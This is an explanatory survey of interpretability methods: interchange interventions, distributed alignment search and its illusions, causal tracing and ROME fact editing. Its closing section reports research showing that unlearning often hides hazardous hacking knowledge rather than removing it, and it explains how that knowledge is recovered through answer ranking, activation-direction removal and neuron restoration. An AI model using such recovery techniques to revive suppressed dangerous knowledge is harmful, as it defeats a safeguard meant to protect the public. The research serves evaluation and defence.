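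A practical test is to look for an input on which the explanations that still fit the outputs make different predictions. For example, a model might refuse requests because it recognises that they are dangerous, or because it reacts to certain English words. Both explanations might fit every prompt in an English test set equally well. Translating a few of the requests into another language would probably distinguish between the two explanations.

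## What do tests that change the mechanism add?

Forcing one intermediate value to 0 distinguished the two XOR programs when their outputs could not. In a trained model, causal-effect scores can show whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each name a city and ask for the capital of its state, and it gets R = 90 right. When researchers replace each city with a made-up name, the model guesses R₀ = 10 of the original answers. They suspect that a part of the model, C, represents the state.

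To test whether the model needs C, they run the normal prompts but copy C's activation from the made-up-name run. Call the number of right answers R₋. To test whether C is enough, they run the made-up-name prompts but restore C's normal activation. Call the number of right answers R₊. Then

necessity = (R − R₋) / (R − R₀)

sufficiency = (R₊ − R₀) / (R − R₀)

They also need to know whether C represents only the state. They copy C from a prompt about a city in another state, and ask 100 control questions that have nothing to do with states, such as the first letter of the city's name:

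specificity = control answers that stay the same / control questions

Here are made-up results for three choices of C, in a model that keeps two copies of the state:

| Choice of C | R₋ | Necessity | R₊ | Sufficiency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations after the first layer | 10 | 100% | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| One copy of the state | 88 | 2.5% | 66 | 70% | 98% |
| Both copies | 18 | 90% | 74 | 80% | 96% |

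The activations after the first layer are necessary and sufficient for this task and any other, because the model computes everything else from them. Only the specificity score shows that they are not a mechanism for finding the state. When a mechanism has two copies, each looks unnecessary because the other takes over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Specificity also means little by itself, since a change that does nothing scores 100%.

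### Swapping Texas for California

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers as the best available standard for checking an explanation. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and traced which internal features contributed to which. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital.

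The general method for testing such a hypothesis is an *interchange intervention*:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm. Here it turns a city into a state, then the state into a capital.
2. Choose a base prompt, about Dallas, and a source prompt, about Oakland.
3. Run the algorithm on the base prompt, but replace its state with the one from the source prompt. Dallas now leads to California, so the algorithm outputs "Sacramento".
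4. Run the model on the source prompt and save the part of the activation that supposedly holds the state.
5. Run the model on the base prompt, put the saved part in place of its own, and see whether the model also answers "Sacramento".

*Interchange accuracy* is the share of prompt pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree. The Anthropic researchers used a variant of this method on the Dallas question. They suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

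Matching outputs could not have shown this, because a model that had memorised "Dallas, so Austin" as a single step would give the same answer. But changing Texas to California should have no effect on that model. The specific answer "Sacramento" also matters, because almost any serious damage to the model could have stopped it from saying "Austin".

The features came from a replacement model, so they may not correspond to parts of the original. But the researchers measured the effect in the original model. Šekrst and Geld point out that if the replacement had misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear.

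The "California" feature might also just make the model more likely to say "Sacramento". Asking a different question would help rule this out. If the feature stands for the state, the same swap should change the answer to "What is the largest city in the state that contains Dallas?" from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

### A benchmark for causal tests

Often nobody has a ready-made feature to swap. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, looks for one by training on interchange interventions. It rotates the coordinates of an activation, swaps the first few rotated coordinates between two runs, rotates back and lets the model finish. Training adjusts the rotation until the model gives the answers that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. With a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

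h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

where h_base and h_source are the two activations and h′ is the patched one. Only the amount of v in the activation changes.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared DAS with other methods on a common benchmark. The benchmark covers the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Everyone uses the same altered prompts, which removes one of the choices that made circuit scores hard to compare. Part of the test data is private.

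One of the benchmark's two tracks, the circuit track, scores methods for finding circuits. Its basic measure is the sufficiency formula above with logit differences in place of counts of right answers, so it is an output-agreement score under ablation. Mueller and colleagues compute it for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and report two averages over these sizes. The *performance ratio* is the average score, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* is the average gap between the score and 1, and 0 is best.

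The causal-variable track uses interchange interventions. A method has to identify where a variable, such as the state, is in the model and how to separate it from the rest of the activation. Researchers then swap the variable and check whether the model's answers change as predicted.

DAS did best on the variable track, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. "Neuron" here means a single coordinate of any activation, which is broader than the multilayer perceptron neurons that the Goodfire team studied. The result therefore doesn't settle whether multilayer perceptron neurons are the right units.

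The comparison also favours DAS because DAS trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores, with the desired answers supplied, while autoencoders train only to reconstruct activations. DAS is evidently the better choice for somebody who already has a hypothesis and labelled examples. But it can't reveal variables that nobody has thought of, and finding those is a large part of why people train autoencoders.

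A shared task in 2025 invited other researchers to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight methods for circuits and one team submitted two methods for variables. Two ideas helped with circuits. One team averaged the importance scores from several methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the data.

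The gains were uneven. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, averaging raised the performance ratio to 2.43, from 2.30 for the best earlier method. Discarding unstable connections improved the distance on that task to 0.02, from 0.03 for the best earlier methods, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it gave a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.09. A performance ratio of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, which is an odd target if the goal is to describe the model.

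The shared task's results include a model with a planted circuit, where methods are scored on how well they separate the circuit's connections from the others (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One older method scored 0.78 and another scored 0.71. Yet on GPT-2 small, the method that scored 0.71 had a much better distance, 0.03 against 0.29. This is only a hint, because it comes from just one planted model, but it suggests that the method whose circuits best reproduce outputs isn't always the one that best finds the right connections.

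On the variable track, the improvements came from letting methods use non-linear functions of the activation. This is progress only if the more flexible methods find variables that the model already uses, rather than creating new ones.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a tiny network how a patch can have exactly the predicted effect through a route that the network never uses. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs x again:

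h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The value h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1.

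Now suppose we patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source activation's component along v is 5/√2 and the base activation's is 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2. We therefore add (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base activation, which changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The patch therefore scores as well as the real pathway for every pair of inputs. It does so by linking two units that the network itself never links: the disconnected unit, which distinguishes the inputs, and the dormant unit, which can affect the output.

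In GPT-2 small, each multilayer perceptron computes 3,072 neuron values and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the running total. So the neuron values can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, without changing the result. These dimensions form the matrix's *null space*, and the remaining dimensions form its *row space*.

Makelov and colleagues used this to design a test. They split the patched direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patched along the row-space part alone. If the direction is a real pathway, this should work about as well as the original patch. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch depended on information that the model can't normally use. Patching the whole component is another check, because it should have an effect if the component normally carries the signal.

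They tried this on the indirect-object task, where the variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. This position helps determine where the name-copying heads attend. DAS found one direction for it in the neurons of a perceptron layer that contributes very little to the known circuit, and another in the running total just after that layer. The table gives the average percentage fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

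| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole perceptron | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction which the name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the running total passed both checks, and the one in the perceptron failed both. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't have depended on anything the perceptron had learned. They also found similar directions for factual recall and linked them to edits of a model's weights.

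### Is it an illusion?

Researchers who had developed DAS disagreed with this reading in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the test to h₃, the one real pathway in the tiny network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), lies mostly in the null space of the output weights, and its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their formula, patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the real pathway fails the test too.

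The same formula gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, which makes it look better than the real one. But if researchers rescale the row-space part to length 1 before patching, as Makelov and colleagues did in practice, both directions give 5 and both pass. Rescaling removes the failure in this network, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the failure worse. The row space here has only one dimension, so the example is too small for the test to tell good directions from bad.

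The more general objection is that activations vary with the input in many directions, some of which can lie in the null space of the next layer. A real representation can therefore have a large null-space part. Wu and colleagues conclude that such findings reflect how networks represent information and are not illusions.

They also argued that the GPT-2 result was too weak to mislead anyone. In their view, changing 4.2% of answers with a patch amounts to finding nothing, and they routinely saw much higher accuracies, such as 85% on a reasoning task in another model. The logit difference can fall sharply without changing the answers. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

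That example is less damaging than it sounds, because GPT-2 small is usually much more confident. Its average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a 46.7% fall in that difference would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently moves the odds halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

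The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produces the source prompt's answer would pass, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model recalls facts in general.

Both groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, they also got about 70% accuracy in the running total and 4% in the perceptron. Makelov and colleagues were right that a patch can change the output through a component that normally does little, but a null-space part doesn't prove this has happened, as Wu and colleagues argued. Their exchange left open whether DAS would find a false pathway that also scores highly, since a high accuracy threshold wouldn't exclude one.

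### Planted shortcuts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by adding false pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They worked with *hidden pathways*, a term that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses for parts of a model that are inactive on normal inputs but affect its behaviour during an intervention.

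Each added unit becomes active only when a certain signal exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the units never affected the models' normal answers. After each intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the units off and see how much of the effect remained. This gives a score based on known facts about the model's internals.

One task was to complete sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In GPT-2 small with one type of pathway, DAS changed the answer as intended in 91% of cases, but in 90% of these successes most of the effect came from the planted units, so high accuracy did not rule out reliance on them. The share of successes that depended mostly on the planted units was between 81% and 100% across all four models and the three types of pathway that were easiest to detect.

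The results varied by task. When the models had to choose between "is" and "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in the largest model. Liu and Chen think DAS takes a shortcut when it is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. They designed the shortcuts to have strong effects, so these percentages show what DAS does when a good shortcut exists, not how often such shortcuts exist.

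Checking whether the patched activation looks unusual didn't identify false successes. On the pronoun task, successes that used a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later neurons to stay within the range they have on normal prompts with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This separated false successes from genuine ones well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range (scores of 0.82 to 1, where 0.5 is chance). When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

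They then applied this check to models without planted pathways. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The check had caught 80% to 94% of the planted pathways that relied on such neurons, so this low rate suggests that false pathways of that type are rare in these models. It had caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range, so it provides almost no evidence about those.

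The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the most likely directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task relied on out-of-range neurons. Nobody knows whether these are actually false pathways, but a researcher should be suspicious when a search still succeeds without access to the signal it was supposed to find.

Changing the search itself also helped. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers during training. This lowered the share of DAS successes that came mostly from easily detected pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, while overall success fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

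### How flexible can the search be?

DAS can only rotate an activation. A more flexible search could use any reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to turn the activation into a new list of numbers, swap some of them and convert the result back. This seems reasonable if models might store variables in complicated ways. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, some map will make any network pass the interchange test for any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Their proof makes five assumptions:

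- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The first two assumptions allow the map to carry out the algorithm's calculation itself. Each input has its own activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activation, calculate whatever variable the algorithm uses and store it among the new numbers. After the swap, the map has to convert the numbers back into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The network therefore passes the test even if it never computed the variable.

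The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. So Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real networks. On a version of the indirect-object task, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the hypothesised algorithm came from the map. These experiments went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

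Restricting the map to rotations blocks this construction and makes the results informative again. Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model through its training. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start, long before the model began to learn the task, while the linear map's score rose roughly with the model's performance. In another experiment, a small network compared pairs of inputs. Linear maps worked in its early layers and much less well in its third, but non-linear maps showed no such difference.

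A linear search assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, and it may miss a real mechanism if the model doesn't. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This makes linear maps a sensible starting point, but people had mostly looked with linear tools, which may miss non-linear storage.

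Testing on new material is another useful restriction. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy on the indirect-object task was low. The map had learned something about particular names, not a general way to read the sentence. Running the same search on a randomly initialised model also takes little effort, and a high score there means that the score comes from the map rather than from anything the model has learned.

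Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) allowed slightly more than a rotation by adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates. They looked for the "carry the one" step in Llama-3.1-8B's addition of two-digit numbers. The model should carry a one for 27 + 64 but not for 18 + 11, so copying the supposed carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using only rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but a search with the added transformation found one that worked well.

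The map had joined two separate directions, one that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without, and one that moved the answer up or down by 10. The same method could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which makes no sense as arithmetic. When the researchers removed both coordinates from the model, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Patching the supposed variable was therefore enough to control the answer, but the model could add almost as well without it. The small drop is not conclusive by itself, because backup components could also explain it.

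For a clearer case, they looked for a variable that no competent model should have, in which the gender of a sentence's subject ("the man" or "the woman") decides whether the verb is singular or plural ("is" or "are"). They found it with the map too, even though the model handles English agreement well. An absurd hypothesis like this is a good control for any search. If gender can be made to control the verb about as reliably as a plausible variable controls its own output, the plausible variable's score is not evidence that the model uses it.

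## Does locating a fact inside a model show where to edit it?

Editing a model's weights changes it permanently, whereas an activation patch lasts for a single run. The obvious way to stop a model from outputting a false or dangerous fact is to find where the model stores it and change the weights there. Some researchers have also taken a successful edit as confirmation that they had found where the fact was stored. Both approaches assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

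### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a widely used way of locating facts, *causal tracing*, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of":

1. In the clean run, researchers save every activation and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the noisy run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
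3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and let the model compute the rest.

The score is the probability that comes back:

tracing effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, and restoring layer 15 at the last token of "Space Needle" raises it to 0.50. The tracing effect is then 0.40, half of the 0.80 drop caused by the noise.

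Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only a multilayer perceptron's contribution there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model is about to output its answer there.

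They concluded that the multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers moves the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of a perceptron as a memory that receives a key, the vector of neuron values, and returns a value, the vector that the perceptron adds to the running total. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

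1. Find the key k. Put "Space Needle" after 50 short random pieces of text and average the neuron values at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value v. Search for a perceptron output at that token that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is a matrix that records which keys are common in Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now responds to the Space Needle's key with the new value. For another key q, the output moves by (v − Wk) times kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k, which is close to zero if q is sufficiently unlike k.

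Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. The table shows results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the share of prompts on which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, on which it still assigns a higher probability to the old answer.

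| | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every layer and token. It worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

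But this was a match between two averages. Middle layers might be good places to edit for reasons unrelated to storage. They come late enough for the model to have recognised the subject, and early enough for attention to carry the result onwards. If storage is the reason, a fact that traces to an unusual layer should be easiest to edit in that layer.

### Checking each fact separately

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

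They scored each edit in three ways. Let p be a probability before the edit and p* the same probability afterwards. Let s be the subject and s′ a similar subject. Let r be the relation (such as "is located in") and r′ a rewording of it. "New" is the false answer the edit is meant to produce.

rewrite score = [p*(new | s, r) − p(new | s, r)] / [1 − p(new | s, r)]

paraphrase score = [p*(new | s, r′) − p(new | s, r′)] / [1 − p(new | s, r′)]

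neighbourhood score = 1 − |p*(new | s′, r) − p(new | s′, r)| / [0.5 + |p(new | s′, r) − 0.5|]

The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The paraphrase score is the same measure averaged over several rewordings of the prompt. The neighbourhood score is 1 if the edit doesn't change the new answer's probability for a similar subject, and 0 if it changes that probability as much as possible. For example, if the edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.80 for the Space Needle, the rewrite score is 0.79/0.99, or 0.80. If it also raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.26 for another Seattle landmark, the neighbourhood score is 1 − 0.24/0.98, or 0.76.

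Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and compared the rewrite score with the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, meaning that facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Across all the layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

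That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, where an edit usually can't work regardless of where the model stores the fact. ROME makes its change at the subject's name, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

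Hase and colleagues' further experiments are a better test. Writing a falsehood into the model may have been the wrong task, so they designed four others that were progressively closer to what tracing measures. Their example was the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain.

| Task | Subject's name | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
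| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the noisy run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

Each task was tested with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one changing a single layer and the other changing five adjacent layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much of it for tracing to explain. Tracing added at most 3.2 points, in fact forcing with fine-tuning. Fact forcing has no practical use, and even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the traces.

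The result also held for the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero. All these tests used short English prompts about simple facts, in models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Where information passes and where an edit can override it

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing success measure different things. Each layer adds to a running total, so editing one layer can override information about a fact even if tracing finds that information passing through a different layer.

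Suppose a model can answer only "Seattle" or "Paris". Layers 3 to 7 each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle", and the logit of "Paris" is 0. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 99.3%, and a perfect tracing method would identify layers 3 to 7.

Suppose an editor makes layer 9 add 8 to the logit of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris" with 95% probability, although layer 9 never stored anything about the Space Needle and the other layers still raise the logit of "Seattle". Suppose instead that the editor deletes layer 5's contribution. This edit fails, because the probability of "Seattle" only falls to 98.2%, even though layer 5 did store part of the fact. An edit's success or failure therefore doesn't prove whether the edited layer stored any of the fact.

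Real layers are less independent than this. Hase and colleagues were surprised that so many layers could override a fact, since later layers need the right input from earlier ones.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads that supposedly represent truthfulness. Under a simple steering method, the selected heads looked very different from random ones. A search for the best possible change to the selected heads then produced an edit about as effective as training the whole model on human preferences. This would seem like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in those heads, except that the same search on 16 random heads often worked just as well.

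Anyone who uses an edit to support a claim about where a fact is located therefore needs to try equally hard to make the same edit elsewhere. Failed attempts would support the claim only if they targeted places that could have affected the output, which excludes a last layer with no attention after it.

Causal tracing was still useful for drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But someone who already knows which layer usually works for editing has little reason to trace each fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, uses an editing toolkit's default layer and skips the tracing.

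### Can better localisation help?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agreed with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, but argued that a different way of locating facts does help in choosing where to edit. They divided recall into two stages. In fact lookup, perceptrons add information such as an athlete's sport to the activations at the athlete's name. In attribute extraction, later components use the sport to produce an answer.

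They suspected that methods which measure only the effect on outputs favour the extraction components, because many facts pass through those components. An edit there could stop the model from giving the old answer to one kind of question but leave the old sport in the activations, where the model could still use it to answer another kind of question.

To find the lookup stage for 1,567 athletes, the researchers trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. This method doesn't work for CounterFact, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For that dataset, they first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the perceptrons that influence the answer through those components.

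They fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training rewarded the new answer and penalised changes to other facts and to ordinary text. They compared the lookup layers with components chosen by causal tracing and a related method, with random components, with all the perceptrons, and with the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters.

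They then tried to recover the original answers in two tests. In one, they asked about the edited facts in multiple-choice form. In the other, they retrained the model on the original answers to half of the edited facts and checked whether the other half returned as well. Edits to the lookup layers withstood both tests better than the alternatives. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

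Guo and colleagues also used probes and found that lookup edits changed the information in the activations more than other edits did. This evidence is less independent for the athletes, because the team had also used probes to choose which layers to edit.

These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly asked whether a new answer appears, while Guo and colleagues also asked whether the old one can return. In the made-up model, the edit to layer 9 would get a high rewrite score but leave everything about Seattle in place in layers 3 to 7. Location can matter a great deal for removing a fact even if it hardly matters for overriding one. However, Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing components for whole groups of facts, so they did not show that tracing one fact more finely predicts the best layer for editing it.

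A search also can't find knowledge in parts of the model it doesn't examine. Hase and colleagues traced only perceptrons. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suggest that erased knowledge often comes back partly because editors overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first vector.

It also matters whether an edit targets a single fact or a whole concept. Removing all information about uranium from a model one fact at a time would require listing every relation in which uranium appears. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) instead looks for the parameters that encode the whole concept, and finds fact-by-fact editing less effective.

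### Does the edited model know the new fact?

If a model has really learned that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also place the tower in France and leave it off a list of Seattle's landmarks. The paraphrase score doesn't test for such implied facts, because its prompts reword the relation but keep the subject's name and the expected answer the same.

ROME's edits work in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues acknowledged. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in another city doesn't change its answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". This is probably because ROME attaches the new fact to a key that the model computes when it reads "Space Needle", and this prompt doesn't contain those words.

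Edits carried over somewhat better to implications that start from the subject's name. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, then had it continue several sentences about him. It wrote that Curie often worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither prompt was about Curie's field, so the edit had done more than replace one memorised answer.

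These details are also invented, since the edit implied only that Curie worked in medicine. Before the edit, the model had continued one of the sentences by mentioning Curie's wife, Marie, and a change of field is no reason to drop her. These are single samples, but Meng and colleagues warned more generally that after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new claims that are probably false.

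They also scored such texts automatically, by comparing their word frequencies with those of texts about subjects that really have the new property. Identical frequencies would score 100. The unedited model scored 31.9, ROME 41.9 and ordinary fine-tuning 40.5. This shows that the edited models write about the right sort of topic. But a text full of medical words would score well even if it contradicted itself, so the score is weak evidence of whether a model draws the right conclusions.

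In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, of the Anthropic Fellows programme, reported that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. For 15 of 18 facts, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work. When they interfered with the neurons that help the model recall that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A wrong answer after an edit may therefore mean that the model has lost one fact and is guessing from related ones.

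### Forgotten or hidden?

*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, often about a whole subject such as hacking. Developers commonly check the result by asking the model questions about the subject. A model that no longer answers them correctly could still hold the knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They tested 23 publicly available models after unlearning, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly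 before unlearning.

This test alone could overstate what the models remember, because the wording sometimes gives an answer away and a model that had lost its knowledge of hacking could still pick it. Cues in the wording are less able to explain the results of the experiments on the models' internals.

The methods appear to hide knowledge in two ways. In the first, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In the second, the right answer forms partway through the model, and later layers suppress it. Four methods did this largely by amplifying neurons that are active on all kinds of text, by a factor of 3 to 50, or hundreds in one case.

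For two other methods, unlearning had shifted the models' activations in one consistent direction whenever they read a cybersecurity question. Removing that shift raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a single direction can't supply answers to hundreds of different questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the models.

In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their original state also brought back some of the right answers. These neurons more likely had been blocking answers stored elsewhere than holding the missing facts themselves, because if a single fact usually takes 44 or more neurons to remove, a few dozen are unlikely to hold many.

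Other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten facts without looking inside the model. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but different questions and strategic prompts recovered some of it. The highest recovery rate was 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

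Retraining a model to test whether it has unlearned facts might teach it those facts again. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger addressed this problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others that could not be worked out from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, as 凤凰网 reports. The retraining did not include the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

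A failed attack of this kind is less conclusive, because a better attack might succeed. The ideal comparison would be a model that never learned the facts. Researchers could get one easily by teaching a model new facts, making it unlearn them, and comparing it with a copy saved before it learned them. But Deeb and Roger warn, in their abstract on the website of the research programme MATS, that tests on facts taught in extra training may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the original training.

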